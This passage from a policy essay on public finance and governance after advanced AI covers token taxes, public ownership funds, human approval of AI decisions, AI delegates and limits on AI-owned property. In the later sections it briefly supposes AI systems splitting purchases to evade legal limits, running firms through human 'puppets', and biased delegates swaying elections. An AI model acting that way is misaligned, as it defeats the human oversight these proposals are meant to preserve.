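A consumption tax could replace lost revenue from taxes on wages without penalising saving. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe labour income and human consumption as the two main tax bases of modern states, and expect AI to erode both gradually. Wages would shrink first, so consumption taxes could raise much of the revenue during the transition.

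These taxes usually take a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's, though governments can design them to be progressive. They also raise little from an owner who reinvests almost everything (see the table), even as that owner gains control of more and more capital.

If AI systems eventually used most resources for their own purposes, taxing human consumption would no longer raise enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing autonomous AI systems at that stage to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. If capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest 90% of what they have left after tax, capital grows by 16.2% a year with a 10% tax on those earnings and by 9% with a 50% tax. The higher tax raises five times as much at first, but after about 25 years the lower one raises more each year. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value income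 now compared with income later.

### The token tax

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10% token tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply to final customers but not to businesses that use AI to make something else.

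The tax revenue would go to the customer's country rather than the country where the model runs. Argentina could therefore collect tax when Argentinians used an American model, even if Argentina had no AI companies of its own.

AI companies could under-report the tokens they are taxed on, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the numbers. If the cloud companies' records were not enough to verify the count, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. If that failed, auditors would inspect the model. The two easier checks still face unsolved technical problems, so governments would have to rely on inspections for now. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers, unless governments kept a register of advanced chips.

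A small country that adopted the tax alone might face retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together.

A token tax is unlikely to replace the revenue from taxes on wages. A bookkeeper who earns $100 for a job might pay $30 in tax. If AI does the job for $1, a 10% token tax raises 10 cents, and the rate would have to be 3,000% to raise $30. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because more efficient software would need fewer operations to process the same text. But revenue from a tax set as a percentage of the price would also fall if competition led companies to pass those savings on to customers.

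Growiec and colleagues rank the token tax as the least effective of the policies they compare, because they expect software's share of income to fall towards zero. This ranking may be too low, since the price of a token also pays for the chips that produce it. Exempting business customers is a bigger problem, because the exemption would cover most AI use in an economy where machines mostly supplied other machines.

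### Trials and bills

Basic income is the only one of these policies with much experimental evidence. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found little reduction in work and some gains in wellbeing and security. They cite German and Finnish results published in 2025. But no country has made a basic income permanent, and the people in these trials received temporary payments in economies where they could still earn wages. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how a basic income would work in a country where almost nobody could earn a wage.

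In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to give the public ownership stakes in the biggest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) explains. A public fund would hold the shares and make payments to the public. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and that the government would gain voting rights and seats on company boards. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

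In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) values the fund at $7 trillion and argues that AI companies are a poor fit for a model that Norway and Alaska built on oil. Divided equally, $7 trillion is about $20,000 per American. At a 4% payout, each would receive roughly $800 a year. That is too little to live on, but the payments would rise if AI companies came to earn a large part of national income.

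The idea has supporters outside the left. President Trump has discussed government stakes with AI companies, according to IANS, although nobody had published details by July. In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on robots, as QOSHE's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, public wealth fund* reports. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want such a fund as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A plausible reason is that if the public owned half of a company, a safety rule that cut its value by $10 billion would cost the public fund $5 billion.

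### Dependence on the state

Kulveit and colleagues object that if governments taxed AI and handed out the proceeds, people would come to depend on the state at the same time as it stopped needing them.

If people received 90% of their income from a monthly government payment, the government could suspend payments to those who joined a protest without losing any tax revenue. Even if it never did this, citizens would know that it could. Evidence from oil states suggests that this danger is greatest where governments are already authoritarian.

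People with neither wages nor payments would have even less power, so the objection does not show that they would be better off without redistribution. But it gives them a reason to settle the terms of redistribution while governments still need people. Irwin and colleagues similarly want countries to pass token taxes before governments lose the incentive to do so.

Broad ownership could reduce this dependence, but only if people controlled what they owned. Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself would keep power widely spread. If the state will collect and share out the income anyway, they see little reason not to let it own everything.

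Under the Sanders bill, citizens would receive payments, but the government would vote the shares. For someone who relies on the money, this is very close to a basic income. Governments can cut such payments. Alaska's oil fund, for example, pays every resident a yearly dividend, but the governor cut it by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year.

Personal accounts would offer more protection. If citizens held shares in their own names, chose among independent fund managers and decided how to vote, a hostile government would have to seize property from millions of people, which is more visible than changing a budget. Courts and police would still have to protect that property, and small shareholders seldom have much say in a company. But millions of them could vote together through their funds, which people who receive only cash payments could not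 do.

Some people will end up with nothing if they can sell their shares, but a ban on sales makes owners less independent of the state. Shares that people cannot sell or move abroad are partly a privilege that the state grants and can redefine. One compromise would be to let people switch between investments and trade anything above a protected minimum. On balance, personal ownership seems safer than cash payments, but a public fund that the government controls has little advantage over such payments.

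### Limits on what people may delegate

Policies on income do not determine who decides what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit how independently AI may act in certain fields. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go further and would favour AI that works as a tool over AI that acts as an agent.

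Legislatures could impose such limits on companies, but limits on military AI would need agreement between rival states. The cost to a company that acts alone depends on which decisions it reserves for people. For the refrigerator company described earlier, having a buyer handle all 10,000 orders would cost $100 per order, or $1 million a year, which is 1% of its spending. If people handled only the 1,000 orders above $20,000, they would decide how 70% of the money is spent, at a cost of $100,000. Reserving a few large decisions for people can therefore be cheap, except where a delay of minutes or hours is expensive.

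A limit has little effect if the company can get around its wording. To stop an AI from splitting large purchases to stay under the limit, the law should count everything the company buys from one supplier in a year. It could also require people to set the selection criteria themselves, which would take more of their time and raise costs.

### Approval with the means to refuse

Requiring a person's approval protects little unless that person can say no. To do so, they need enough time to examine the decision, information they can understand, a workable alternative, and assurance that their employer will not punish them for a delay. A hospital manager who rejects an AI's staffing plan at 6 p.m. will have to accept it if nobody can produce another by morning.

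Lawmakers, regulators or insurers could require all this. The European Union's 2024 AI Act already requires part of it, because developers must design high-risk systems so that human overseers can override or stop them. But the Act sets no minimum time for an overseer to consider each decision.

At the earlier price of $50 a check, checking all 10,000 orders would cost the refrigerator company $500,000 a year, which a rival could save by skipping the checks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more such rules cost companies, the stronger their incentive to evade them. Countries face the same pressure. If human approval held one country's growth to 3% a year while another grew by 5%, the second economy would double relative to the first in about 36 years. The most powerful countries might then be those whose people had the least say, so Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mainly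 as stopgaps that require international cooperation.

Human approval of an AI's plans becomes a formality when the person approving them signs everything. A low refusal rate does not prove that this has happened, but a regulator could test whether a hospital could really refuse such plans by ordering it to run for a day on one made by its own staff.

### AI that represents citizens

People could use AI to keep up with it instead of slowing it down. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for individuals' interests. A resident might tell her delegate that she cares most about quiet streets and low rents. The delegate would read every planning application in the city, object to any that threatened either, and negotiate with the developers' AI systems.

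A person could start using an AI delegate without anyone else's agreement and would benefit immediately, so competition would help the idea spread. But the delegate's influence would depend on public bodies agreeing to take its submissions seriously. Lawmakers would also have to require the company that runs it to act for the user rather than for advertisers or the government. The gap in influence between rich and poor might widen if rich people could afford much better delegates.

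Delegates could also concentrate power in the company that makes them. Suppose an election is evenly split, and 60% of voters follow advice from delegates that run on the same model. If a small bias in that model moved one in twenty of those voters from one candidate to the other, the result would change from 50–50 to 53–47.

Representation would become a formality if people approved whatever their delegates proposed, or if a city's AI summarised a million AI-written objections that no official read. People could guard against the first problem by writing down their priorities in advance and occasionally checking them against what the delegate had done, but most would find it hard to tell whether a delegate had argued well. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that giving citizens more direct influence would be enough, because a state that followed public opinion more closely would be more exposed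 to manipulation of that opinion.

### Limits on AI-held property

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets and its participation in markets. This would prevent AI systems from coming to own most of the economy by reinvesting their earnings. Every country that registers companies would have to agree, because an AI-run business could move to any country that did not. A country that acted alone would lose some registrations and investment, but it could still bar AI-owned companies from trading in its market. Such a ban would matter much more in a large market like the United States than in a small one like Uruguay.

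Barring AI from owning anything has little downside for a company as long as its AI works well without property. The downside would be much larger if Salib and Goldstein are right that AI systems with goals of their own are safer when they have something to lose.

A law requiring each company to have a human owner or representative could be meaningless if people held these roles only on paper. Growiec and colleagues mention that an AI might operate through human "puppets". One person could fill the role for 1,000 companies and spend two hours a year on each. Courts could ask whether the person was able to replace the AI and spend the company's money, and had enough time to know when to do so.

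A government that could not tell who was really in control could still limit how fast any large holding grew. Trammell and Patel suggest extending the minimum-spending rule for charitable foundations to individuals. The minimum would have to rise with returns, because a holding that earned 100% a year would still grow by 90% if its owner had to spend only 5% of it.
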